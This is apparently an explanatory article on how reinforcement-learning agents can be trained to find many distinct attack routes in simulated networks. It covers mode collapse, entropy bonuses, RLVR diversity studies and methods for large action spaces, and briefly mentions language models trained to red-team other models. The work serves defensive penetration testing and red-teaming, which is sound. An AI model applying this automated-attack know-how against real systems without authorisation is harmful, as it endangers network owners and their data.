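# Exploration in deep reinforcement learning for finding many distinct attack strategies in very large action spaces

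## What is being searched for, and why one answer is not enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network. Its best-known successes are in games, but it can also look for weaknesses in a system. When the agent acts in a simulation of the system and receives a reward each time the system fails, training becomes a search for ways to make the system fail. The system under attack, called the target, might be a computer network, an opponent in a game, or a language model. Attacking one's own system in this way to find and repair its weaknesses is called red-teaming.

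People have long searched for attacks on computer systems by hand. *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator for training attack agents, describes penetration testing as the authorised practice of simulating attacks on a network to find its vulnerabilities. The work is slow and expensive because it takes experienced people who can plan many steps ahead and adapt to each new network, so there is interest in automating it. But an agent that has learned one working attack tends to keep using it and stop looking for others. This isn't obviously a problem, since one working attack is already a discovery.

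### A network with two routes

Suppose a simulated small office has a few staff computers and a payroll server. The agent starts in control of one staff computer and has to reach the payroll server. There are two routes, one through the file server that takes three actions and one through an administrator's computer that takes five.

The state is which machines exist, how they connect, and which of them the agent controls at a given moment. An action is anything the agent can do in one step, such as scanning part of the network or trying to gain access to a machine, and the action space is the set of all available actions. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In this example, the reward is 10 for reaching the payroll server and 0 for everything else. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the server or has used up, say, 100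 steps. The simulator then resets.

The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, the short route is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 at the start and the long one 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. Both routes get the agent to the payroll records every time, but a policy that maximises return always takes the short one. The owner of the office would presumably want to know about both.

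Simulators in published research can be only a little bigger than this. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes experiments from 2022 on CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in automated defence. The network has nine user machines and four servers in three subnets (separate sections of a network). Four bits record the condition of each machine, so the state is a string of 52 bits. The attacker can scan a subnet or a machine, exploit a service, raise its level of access, or disrupt the most important server. The reward here is the defender's and consists of penalties: 0.1 per turn for each ordinary machine on which the attacker has administrator access, 1 for each such server, 10 for disruption of the key server, and 1 whenever the defender has to restore a machine.

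Neither side sees the full state. A real intruder starts without a map of the network, so *NASimJax* treats penetration testing as a partially observable problem, in which the agent sees only part of the state and must act to learn more. In the office example, an agent that always heads for the file server never scans the administrator's part of the network, so it never learns that the long route exists.

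### From a table to a neural network

The simplest way to learn in such a setting is to keep a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. A table would work for the toy office. For CybORG, 52 bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations, and though most of them never occur, no agent could visit enough states to fill in the table. A table also doesn't generalise, because experience in one state changes only that state's row, even when another state differs only in whether the agent has scanned an irrelevant printer. A neural network computes its estimates for all states from one shared set of weights, so an update after one state also shifts the estimates for similar states.

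Two main families of method learn directly from experience, without building a model of how the target behaves. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes value-based methods, which leave the policy implicit in a set of estimated values, from policy optimisation, which represents the policy explicitly and adjusts it.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the standard example of a value-based method. It estimates the action value Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

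Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, E an average over chance, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. On the short route the last action is worth 10, the one before it 9, and the first 8.1: value spreads backwards from the payroll server. Training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides of the equation. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network one output per action, so that a single pass yields the value of every action. Their agent took the action with the highest value, except that with probability ε it took a random one, and they lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. It also learned from random samples of its stored past experience, because consecutive steps are too much alike to learn from efficiently. It beat earlier methods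 on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. That was 2013; by 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a later system had succeeded on 57 of them.

Those first games had between 4 and 18 actions. Simulated penetration tests can have thousands, even in fairly small scenarios (Tran, Akella and colleagues, 2021, *Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing*). DQN has to score every action at every step.

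Policy-gradient methods work on the probabilities themselves. The network outputs a probability π(a | s) for each action, and training nudges its weights in the direction

E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ].

Here A is the advantage, the amount by which action a does better than the policy's average in that state, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that raises log π fastest. Actions that turned out better than average become more probable and the others less so. The danger is a nudge that is too big. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the usual remedy, PPO. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

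min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A ),

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With c at 0.2, once a good action has become 20 percent more probable than it was, pushing it further earns nothing in that update. The same holds in reverse for a bad action. PPO is still in wide use. The network defenders discussed below all rely on it, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes it as the point of departure for a new way of training language models.

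A trained DQN agent that always picks the highest-value action will take only one of the two routes, but an explicit policy could, in principle, choose the file server with 60 percent probability and the administrator's computer with 40 percent.

### A run, a strategy and a set of strategies

An attack strategy is a way of making the target fail that the agent can repeat. A single successful run, such as an episode in which the agent reaches the payroll server on the office network, may be luck, because simulators such as CybORG decide by chance whether some actions work. Even ten thousand successful runs may all belong to one strategy, since they might scan machines in different orders but go through the file server every time. A set of strategies for this office would contain both the file-server route and the administrator route, and the number of successful runs does not show whether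 the search has found both.

A policy's score does not show which strategy it uses. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) compared several training algorithms on simulated networks that changed from episode to episode, and found that algorithms with similar scores could learn vastly different behaviour. Policies from separate training runs can also amount to the same strategy, and a single policy that splits its probability between two attack routes contains two strategies.

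The number of distinct strategies depends on which features of the attacks are compared. Someone who plans to repair the file server can count every run through it as the same attack, but someone tuning an alarm that detects bursts of activity needs to count fast and slow runs through it as different attacks.

### Why want several

Foley and Highnam remark that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to deal with every attack. Their results show what happens to a defender that has trained against too few attacks. CybORG comes with two scripted attackers that both target the key server. B-line knows the network layout and takes nearly the same direct path each time. Meander starts without knowing the layout and works its way through the subnets. Foley and Highnam trained one defender against each attacker, then trained a controller that chooses between the two defenders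 from moment to moment. A perfect score is 0.

| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against B-line only | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained against Meander only | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller choosing between the two | −11.01 | −5.84 |

The B-line specialist lost more than eight times as much to Meander as the Meander specialist did. The controller fixes this only for attackers it has already encountered. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested a top entry from the second CAGE challenge, which also picks between specialists. They changed the attackers only by making them do nothing with probability one half at every turn, which made the attacks slower but no more sophisticated. In the worst case, the defender's score fell by 1,982 percent because it mistook the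 slowed Meander for B-line and chose the wrong specialist. King and colleagues' own defender, which represents the network as a graph of machines and connections, did at least as well against the slowed attackers as against the originals. Against the original attackers, the specialists did slightly better overall, with a total score of −54.57 to the graph-based defender's −57.30.

A defender trained on one attack may therefore remain vulnerable to others, but this is not inevitable. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Ramamurthy and Dhir, 2025), a graph-based defender trained only on Meander scored −15.93 against B-line, and one trained only on B-line scored −20.76 against Meander, though with a wide spread. The paper gives no scores for these defenders against the attackers they trained on, so the size of the drop is unknown, and the 2022 figures come from an earlier version of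 the contest. Still, both scores are far better than −61. Part of the older defenders' brittleness seems to come from how they represented the network, and better design can remove that part without any new attacks. However, King and colleagues found that a defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained on both attackers, which suggests that variety helps even against a familiar attacker.

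Where would more variety come from? Ramamurthy and Dhir kept to the two attackers supplied with the contest because, they say, designing a good one is hard. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) tests its defenders against five, and all five are variants of Meander and B-line, although the paper itself lists more diverse adversaries among the things that set real networks apart from simulated ones. A search that returned several distinct strategies would supply what people now write by hand. (Whether a defender gets better with every attack added to its training is another matter, and work on language models suggests that it need not.)

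Repair is another reason to look for more than one route. Suppose the search finds the file-server route and the office closes it. The administrator route is still open, and to find it, someone has to change the simulation and train the agent again, then repeat this after the next repair. If there are twenty routes, this takes twenty searches, plus one more that finds nothing. Starting each search from the previous policy might save a good deal of training time, but the repairs would still come one at a time. The office may also choose the wrong repair. The file-server and administrator routes both end at the payroll server, so hardening that machine might close both, but someone who knows only one route can't see this.

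A strategy that works in the simulator may also fail on a real network. The file-server route, for example, may exist only because whoever built the simulation left out a firewall rule that the real office has. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack agents often fail outside the networks they trained on. The agents trained on five versions of an office network that differed only in the machines' numerical addresses, and were then tested on a sixth. Agents built on pretrained language models did best, but they needed more computation and tended to get stuck in loops of repeated or invalid actions. Success in one simulator is therefore weak evidence of success elsewhere. The study does not show that the second-best strategy would have worked where the best one failed, but if nobody knows which strategy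 will transfer, it is better to have more than one to try.

### When one is enough

Sometimes only the worst case matters. Suppose the office will connect the payroll server to the network only if no attacker can reach it within ten steps. Once one strategy reaches it in three, finding a second doesn't change the decision. Similarly, for someone who wants to know the most damage an attack could do, computing time spent on a second route is time not spent strengthening the first. Breadth can also require more training. Ramamurthy and Dhir's general defender needed 3 to 10 times as much training to match specialised ones. That figure is for defenders, and for generality across network layouts as well as attackers, so it gives at most a rough idea of how much more training an attacker would need for breadth.

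This seems right if the attack already found is the worst one, but a search that stopped at the first attack that worked gives little reason to believe that. If the agent had found the five-step route first and stayed with it, the office would have underestimated its problem. A second strategy is therefore of some use even to someone who cares only about the worst case, at least as a check on the first.

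Anyone who wants several strategies has four things to decide. The first is which actions the agent can take and how to organise them, since there may be thousands. The second is how the agent will explore, which means taking actions to learn what they lead to and not only because they already seem best. The third is which features of a run to compare when judging whether two strategies differ. Researchers call these features the behaviour descriptor, and without one the search may return the file-server route a hundred times. The fourth is how to estimate coverage, here the share of existing strategies that the search has reached, because finding two routes does not show whether two exist or twenty.

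## Why ordinary training settles on one strategy

An agent can end up with only the file-server route in two ways. It may never have reached the payroll server through the administrator's computer, or it may have done so many times early in training and then stopped because training moved the probability onto the file-server route. So an agent that explores more widely can still lose the routes it finds. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a trained policy narrows to one or a few of the solutions that work.

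### Reaching a strategy

Suppose the simulator offers 300 actions at every step and an attack needs five particular ones in a row. An untrained policy acts roughly at random, so the agent needs about 300⁵, or 2.4 × 10¹², attempts on average to succeed once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take 77 years. Until then, every reward is zero, so every advantage is also zero and training can't improve the policy.

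Now suppose the agent can recognise each right step, keep it and return to it. It needs about 300 tries to find each of the five right actions, or 5 × 300 = 1,500 tries in total. This assumes that each step has exactly one right action and that no later action undoes an earlier step. The total also excludes the actions the agent takes to return to the last step it found.

The figure of one in 2.4 trillion also assumes that one wrong action spoils the whole attempt. In many simulators, a wrong action only wastes a turn, and the agent keeps its access to a machine until the episode ends. Random play then makes all five right moves in about one of every 42,000 episodes of 100 steps. That is still over four million actions, when 1,500 tries would have been enough. Exploration bonuses, which give the agent extra reward for reaching situations it has seldom met, are one way to provide feedback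 on the steps in between.

Random play also favours short attacks. If a wrong action does spoil the attempt, a three-action route takes 300³ (27 million) attempts to find, and a five-action route takes 90,000 times as many. Training will almost certainly start to reinforce the short route before the agent finds the longer one.

### Keeping more than one

Suppose the agent has found both routes and they pay equally well. It is easiest to see what happens next if each whole route counts as one action, so that an episode is a single choice. The policy gives every action a a score θ and a weight w = e^θ, and the action's probability π(a) is its weight divided by the total weight W. (This is a softmax policy, the usual last layer of a policy network.) If J is the average reward, the exact gradient changes the scores at the rate

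dθ(a)/dt = π(a) · (r(a) − J).

Here r(a) − J is the advantage, and the factor π(a) makes each action's gain proportional to how often the policy already takes it. Two actions with the same reward r therefore gain at different speeds. Because dw/dt = w · dθ/dt, each of the two weights obeys

dw/dt = w² (r − J) / W, and so d(1/w)/dt = −(r − J) / W.

The last expression is the same for both actions. The difference 1/w₁ − 1/w₂ therefore never changes, however long training goes on.

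Suppose the file-server route starts with weight w₁ = 2 and the administrator route with w₂ = 1. Then 1/w₂ is always 1/2 more than 1/w₁, so 1/w₂ stays above 1/2 and w₂ stays below 2. The weight w₁ has no such limit. It keeps growing as long as the policy sometimes takes an action that fails, because J is then below r. The file-server route's 2:1 lead at the start therefore grows until it has nearly all the probability, even though it was never the better route.

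How soon this happens depends on the number of failing actions. The changes in θ sum to zero across all actions (*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, 2020), so the weights of the failing actions can be calculated from those of the other two. The numbers below assume that each failing action starts with weight 1.

| Leader's weight | Runner-up's weight | Runner-up's share of successes | Success rate with 1 failing action | Success rate with 298 failing actions |
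|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 75% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 14% | 99% | 4% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 2% | 99.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.2% | over 99.99% | 77% |

With one failing action, training could stop at a 99 percent success rate and the policy would still use the second route in one success out of seven. With 298 failing actions, the second route has almost disappeared by the time the policy succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. Stopping early to keep both routes therefore works worst when the action space is large. The table is for a policy that has a separate score for every action, whereas a neural network's shared weights make the scores depend on each other.

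When the rewards differ, as with the 8.1 and 6.6 of the office example, training eventually settles on the better route, even if that route starts out less probable. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved this for one-step problems in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. If no two actions have the same average reward, a softmax policy converges with probability 1 to the best action, even when training estimates the gradient from single random samples and never reduces its step size. The probability of every other action, including the second best, therefore falls to zero. Convergence can take a long time, however. While J is still close to zero, the longer route pulls further ahead whenever it is more than about 1.24 times as probable as the short one, and a training run may stop before the order reverses.

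Sampling noise matters most when the two routes are equally likely. The exact gradient would preserve the tie, but training estimates the gradient from a batch of samples. If a batch contains eight successes, they split four and four only 27 percent of the time. Usually one route gets the larger update and becomes more likely in the next batch. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, compare this to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour adds more balls of that colour. They analyse GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of K answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. For two correct answers, the expected change per update in log(π₁/π₂) is proportional to π₁ − π₂, so the more probable answer tends to gain further. They also tested this on a small artificial problem with three correct outputs. The output that was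 most probable at the start took over, and when all three started equal, an arbitrary one did.

Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, most groups don't contain it. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, which is slightly too strong. Mei and colleagues show that in their setting no action's probability can fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the updates, so the policy tries every action infinitely often. This guarantee is not much use in practice, because even if the probability were exactly 1/t, the agent would try the rare action only about seven times on average between update 1,000 and update 1,000,000.

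A policy that always takes one route earns the same return as one that splits evenly between two equally good routes, so the reward does not favor variety. This may also narrow the range of attacks used by language models trained to attack other models. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) saw an attacker narrow even against a defender that never changed, and tentatively attributed this to rewarding only success. The study had one run per condition.

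### Noise, entropy bonuses and restarts

Random actions can find variations one or two steps away from what the agent already does, but not long detours. DQN uses the simplest kind of randomness. With ε at 0.1 and 300 actions, the agent takes any given action other than its favourite with probability 1/3,000. Once it favours the file server, it needs about 3,000⁵ attempts to complete the five-action attack by chance, assuming none of its favourite actions lies on that route. An untrained agent would complete it a hundred thousand times sooner.

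An entropy bonus acts on the policy itself. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and the bonus adds τ times the entropy to the reward. The best policy is then proportional to e^(r/τ), according to *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024). For two equally good routes this is exactly what one wants, since the optimum splits evenly between them. For the office's unequal routes it depends heavily on τ:

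- With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy prefers the short route by nearly five million to one.
- With τ = 1 and 298 failing actions, it gives the long route 16 percent and the failing actions 7 percent, which is a good result.
- With τ = 2, it spends 78 percent of its attempts on actions that fail.

The usable range of τ is narrow and shrinks as the action space grows. With a million failing actions, τ = 1 would put more than 99 percent of the probability on failure. Lowering τ to about 0.5 would prevent this but leave the long route with 4 percent.

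Training may not reach that optimum either. Lochab and colleagues point out that the gradient of the entropy is weighted by current probability, so an entropy bonus does little to restore an answer that has become rare. They trained three language models on 10,000 maths problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO raised the average share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 0.2, 2.1 and 0.6 percentage points. However, the correct solutions became more alike, as the share of mathematical expressions that appeared in only one correct solution to a problem fell from 0.182 to 0.154. Their own method, which directly encourages an even split among correct answers, gained 3.5, 3.6 and 4.8 points and raised that share to 0.215. They were testing their own proposal, but the entropy bonus's poor results are consistent with its weak gradient for rare answers.

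The strength of the push needed to prevent collapse also depends on its timing. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. They analyse a simplified version with ten possible answers and a push towards giving each the same probability. When the strength of the push is below 0.1, only collapsed policies are stable, and the answer that starts out most likely nearly always wins. Above about 0.28, only spread-out policies are stable. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting policy, and a weaker push can prevent collapse if it comes before one answer has pulled ahead. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, changes how fast the policy collapses but doesn't prevent it. These thresholds don't carry over to the office network, because a majority reward favours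 whichever answer is already most common and so drives collapse more strongly than a reward for real success.

The remaining option is to restart training with a different random seed. If one run settles on one route because of a small early lead, another might settle on the other. This works when the strategies are about equally easy to reach, but finding all of twenty equally likely strategies takes about 72 complete training runs on average. When one strategy is far easier to reach, new seeds mostly find it again. In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022), two agents play a game called Monster-Hunt. Each gets 2 points for eating an apple and 5 if both meet the monster together, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. In all 20 restarts, ordinary policy-gradient training learned to eat apples and not to hunt.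 On each of two maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, four restarts of ordinary training gave two visibly different ways of winning, while four runs of the paper's proposed method, which steers each new run away from the strategies already found, gave four.

### Does training narrow language models?

The largest test of this comes from language models that learn maths and programming by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Before this training, the pretrained base model can already produce many kinds of solution. Researchers disagree about whether the training adds new solutions or only concentrates probability on some of the old ones.

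The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a hard problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training lowers the 1 percent to 0.01 percent, that chance drops to 2.5 percent, while pass@1 hardly changes. Raising the success rate on an easier problem from 40 to 90 percent increases pass@1 substantially but has no visible effect on pass@256. Concentration should therefore make the two models' pass@k curves cross, with the trained model ahead at small k and the base model ahead at large k.

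*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. It used six maths benchmarks, with the same sampling settings and no worked examples in the prompts, and ran similar comparisons on programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more maths problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell steadily.

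They also tried the obvious remedies. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did raising the trained model's temperature until its output had as much entropy as the base model's, but the base model still did better at large k in both cases. The temperature result suggests that lost randomness explains only part of the narrowing. A penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

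The main objection is that a model can get the right answer through bad reasoning, and a large k gives it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also right. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on five maths benchmarks. The ordinary pass@k curves met or crossed, as before. The paper attributes this to flawed base-model solutions, which the stricter count removes, though the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

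Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that each model could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the harder AIME24 competition problems, the base model had one for 5 out of 6 and the trained model for 4 out of 6. These samples are small. The programming results seem to answer the objection better, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by luck and the curves behaved the same way there. So luck probably explains part of the gap in maths but not much of the gap in programming.

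Later replies examined when the narrowing happens and what causes it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes it to the form of the drift penalty. The common form, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own answers, so the penalty is small when the model stops giving a kind of answer that the base model used to give. Forward KL averages over the base model's answers, so it penalises that loss. In the paper's experiments, reverse KL led to a single style of solution and forward KL to several. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that shrinkage and expansion can both occur, as parts of a two-stage process, and studies this process in two models trained on 7,500 maths problems.

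*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) most directly challenges the claim that training adds nothing. It found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This alone is weak evidence, because the base model might have solved them with another 256 attempts. But the paper also trained variants that updated only on prompts with a given success rate. Updating only on prompts where all eight sampled answers had failed raised pass@256 above the base model on both benchmarks. Updating on prompts that the model often solved could lower pass@256, and the drop was larger at higher success rates. In ordinary training, the losses eventually outweighed the gains. These results suggest that training finds some new solutions and loses old ones mainly because it keeps rewarding what already works.

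All of these studies count solved problems, but a model can solve many problems while always using the same strategy. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, counted strategies instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries and sorted the correct queries by their structure. Training raised pass@1 on the BIRD benchmark from 25.3 percent to between 52 and 56 percent. GRPO lowered pass@128 from the base model's 73.6 percent to between 68 and 69 percent, and a method with a forward-KL penalty did no better, so that remedy does not seem to work everywhere. MaxRL, another existing method, kept pass@128 at 73.7 percent but averaged 6.2 distinct correct strategies per question. The new method that Moussa and colleagues propose averaged 9.1, with almost the same pass@128.

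GRPO and the other existing methods kept only 34 to 39 percent of the base model's correct strategies. Some of that loss comes from sampling, because a fresh set of 128 samples from the base model would also miss a few of its rare strategies. But the new method kept 62 percent when measured the same way, so sampling cannot explain most of the loss. On some questions, the trained models settled on a strategy that the base model had rarely used, which does not fit the simple rule that the early leader wins. This could happen because of shared weights or because the rare strategy succeeds more often.

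These models started with a set of strategies and lost some of them. An agent that starts from random behaviour on a simulated network has no strategies at first, so it must find some before losing them can become a problem.

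## Making a very large action space searchable

How long an untrained agent takes to find its first strategy depends heavily on how many actions it can choose from at each step. Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, give the formulas for two network simulators. In NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, an action names one machine and something to do to it. With H machines there are

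H × (exploits + privilege escalations + scans)

actions, where the bracket counts the available types of each. (Privilege escalation means raising one's level of access on a machine.) Six types and 100 machines make 600 actions, and 500 machines make 3,000.

In the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, it also matters which machine the agent acts from. With S subnets, the number of actions is

H × [ (H − 1) × a + S × b + c ],

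where a counts the types of action from one machine against another, b the types against a whole subnet, and c the types that a machine performs on itself. Suppose these are 2, 1 and 3. A network of 100 machines in 10 subnets then has 100 × (99 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 3) = 21,100 actions, and one of 500 machines in 50 subnets has 500 × (499 × 2 + 50 × 1 + 3) = 525,500. Five times as many machines make about 25 times as many actions. An agent that needs five particular actions in a row would need about 4 × 10²⁸ random attempts in the larger network.

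The formula gives an upper limit. The 100-machine scenario that Tran and colleagues used in 2021 had 4,646 actions, fewer than its 9,900 ordered pairs of machines, presumably because each machine can act only on machines in its own subnet and adjacent ones.

Games and text can have far larger action spaces. In StarCraft II, which DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned to play at grandmaster level in 2019, a command combines what to do, with which units, and where. With 100 kinds of command, any group chosen from 20 units, and 10,000 map positions, there would be about 10¹² possible commands. A message of 20 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms.

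Shrinking the list of actions by a factor of ten makes a five-action attack 100,000 times easier to find by chance, and it also makes it easier to keep a second strategy. But each way of shortening the list can remove a strategy that nobody knew about.

### Masking actions that cannot work

Most actions are impossible at any given moment. For example, an agent can't attack from a machine that it doesn't control. A mask uses preconditions like this one to rule out actions. The policy network still scores every action, but the program replaces the scores of unavailable actions with minus infinity before it turns scores into probabilities, so those actions get probability zero. A DQN agent can leave unavailable actions out when it picks the action with the highest value.

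The reduction is largest at the start. Suppose the agent in the 100-machine network controls one machine, knows the other nine in its subnet, and can scan that subnet and one neighbouring subnet. It has 9 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 = 23 available actions out of 21,100. Once it controls all ten machines and has discovered ten more in the neighbouring subnet, it has 10 × (19 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3) = 430. Yang and Liu point out that this growth is a difficulty, since in most reinforcement learning research the agent has all its actions from the beginning.

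A mask that follows the simulator's own rules excludes no working attacks, but a stricter mask can. For example, a mask written from a network diagram will block a link that the diagram leaves out, even if the simulated network contains it. The agent will then never use that link, however long it trains, although a forgotten link is the kind of weakness the search should find.

Masking actions that the agent has already tried is also risky. If an exploit works only half the time, banning it after the first failure would block that attack route in half of all episodes. Yang and Liu use a learned penalty to discourage repeated actions instead of forbidding them. Tran and colleagues describe a 2018 method in which hand-written rules penalize irrelevant actions, so the agent learns to avoid them but can still try them.

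### Splitting an action into parts

A CAGE action has three parts: what to do, from which machine, and against what. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, use the similar example of a firewall change with six parts, including the permission, the source address and the port. A network that scores complete actions needs one output for every combination of parts. If it scores the parts separately, it needs only one for each option in each part. In the 500-machine network, 6 types of action, 500 sources and 550 targets (machines and subnets) need 1,056 outputs instead of 525,500.

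However, those outputs can combine in 1.65 million ways, so more than two thirds of them are meaningless or duplicates. For instance, a policy might pair an attack on a single machine with a subnet. Palmer and colleagues warn that a policy may often pick invalid combinations, and that the agent still has to explore the valid ones.

For anyone who wants several strategies, it matters a great deal whether the network chooses the parts independently or one after another. Suppose one exploit works only on the file server and another only on the administrator's computer. Separate network heads choose the exploit and the machine independently. If p is the probability of the first exploit and q the probability of the file server, the chance of a working pair is

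p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q).

When p and q are both one half, the policy uses both routes equally but fails half the time, because it sends exploits to the wrong machine. It succeeds every time only if p and q are both 1 or both 0, which means using a single route. A policy that chooses whole actions earns the same expected reward from one good route as from an even split between two, but with independent heads the single route earns more.

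Choosing the parts in turn avoids this. The policy can pick each machine half the time and then always pick the exploit that suits it. After each choice, a mask can also remove the options that no longer fit. However, each action then requires several decisions and an order in which to make them. Language models already generate text this way, which turns one choice among 10⁹⁴ messages into 20 choices, each among 50,000 word fragments.

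### Splitting the action's number

Some simulators identify each action only by a number, which doesn't show the action's parts. Tran and colleagues' HA-DRL method splits this number among several agents. If the actions run from 0 to 999, three agents choose one digit each. Tran, Standen and colleagues (2022) work through a smaller case in *Cascaded Reinforcement Learning Agents for Large Action Spaces in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, with 27 actions and three agents that have three choices each. If the agents choose 2, 1 and 0, the first two choices give 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, and the third gives 7 × 3 + 0 = 21, so the simulator runs action 21. As a rule of thumb, they suggest 10 to 15 choices per agent. The number of agents grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Six agents with nine choices each could cover all 525,500 actions of the large network, since 9⁶ is 531,441.

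The 2021 tests compared HA-DRL with a single DQN-type agent on CybORG networks of 6 to 100 machines. With 60 and 70 machines, the single agent learned the best policy in only one run out of four. With 100 machines and 4,646 actions, it made no progress. HA-DRL began to improve on that network after about 4,000 episodes and reached a policy that used the fewest possible actions.

This is good evidence that the method finds an attack, but not that it finds several. In the 50-machine network, each of the three trained agents used only two or three of its choices, so together they could produce at most 27 of the 1,326 actions. The agents also choose their digits at the same time from the same state, so HA-DRL has the same trouble with mixtures as independent heads. Because each agent's reward depends on what the others do, Tran and colleagues don't guarantee that the combined policy is the best.

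In a hierarchy, the first agent can stop choosing a whole group of actions too early. Suppose it chooses between two blocks of 100 actions, and the other agents still choose at random within the block. Ten actions work in the first block and only one works in the second. The first block succeeds ten times as often, so it looks better even if the one working action in the second leads to a more serious attack. The first agent may stop choosing the second block before the other agents can pick out that action reliably.

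Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection to hierarchies in *Breaking the Grid*. They prove that a hierarchical policy loses at least the probability of choosing a wrong group times the gap in value between the best action and the best one outside its group. In the office example, if the first steps of the two routes are in different groups, a policy that picks the longer route's group half the time loses about 0.8, half the difference between 8.1 and 6.6. But someone who wants both routes would gladly accept this loss, so the bound is a weak argument against hierarchies here. Abandoning a group too early seems the more serious problem.

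### Searching near a proposed action

Another approach gives every action a position in space, called an embedding, so that what the agent learns about one action carries over to its neighbours. Later methods followed the design of Wolpertinger, a method from 2015. One network, the actor, proposes a point, which may not match any real action. The program looks up the nearest real actions, perhaps 50 of them, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value Q of each. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the critic doesn't have to score the rest of the action space. But the lookup needs a stored table of all actions, and in Hoppe and colleagues' tests it ran out of memory at 10¹⁰ actions.

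Their own method, Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning (DGRL), does not need the table. It treats an action as a list of whole numbers, such as how much stock to hold of each of 20 products. The actor proposes a value for each number, and the program varies each one independently by up to L steps, with small changes more likely than large ones. If the proposal is 5 and L is 2, the program draws 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The program draws a few dozen complete actions this way, and the critic chooses among them.

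To improve the actor, the program scatters 40 more candidates around the actor's proposal and trains the actor to move its proposal towards their average position, weighted by e^(Q/τ). The actor therefore learns from distances, without assigning a probability to every action. Decision time in a maze task stayed near 3.3 milliseconds as the number of actions rose from 5⁵ to 50⁵⁰.

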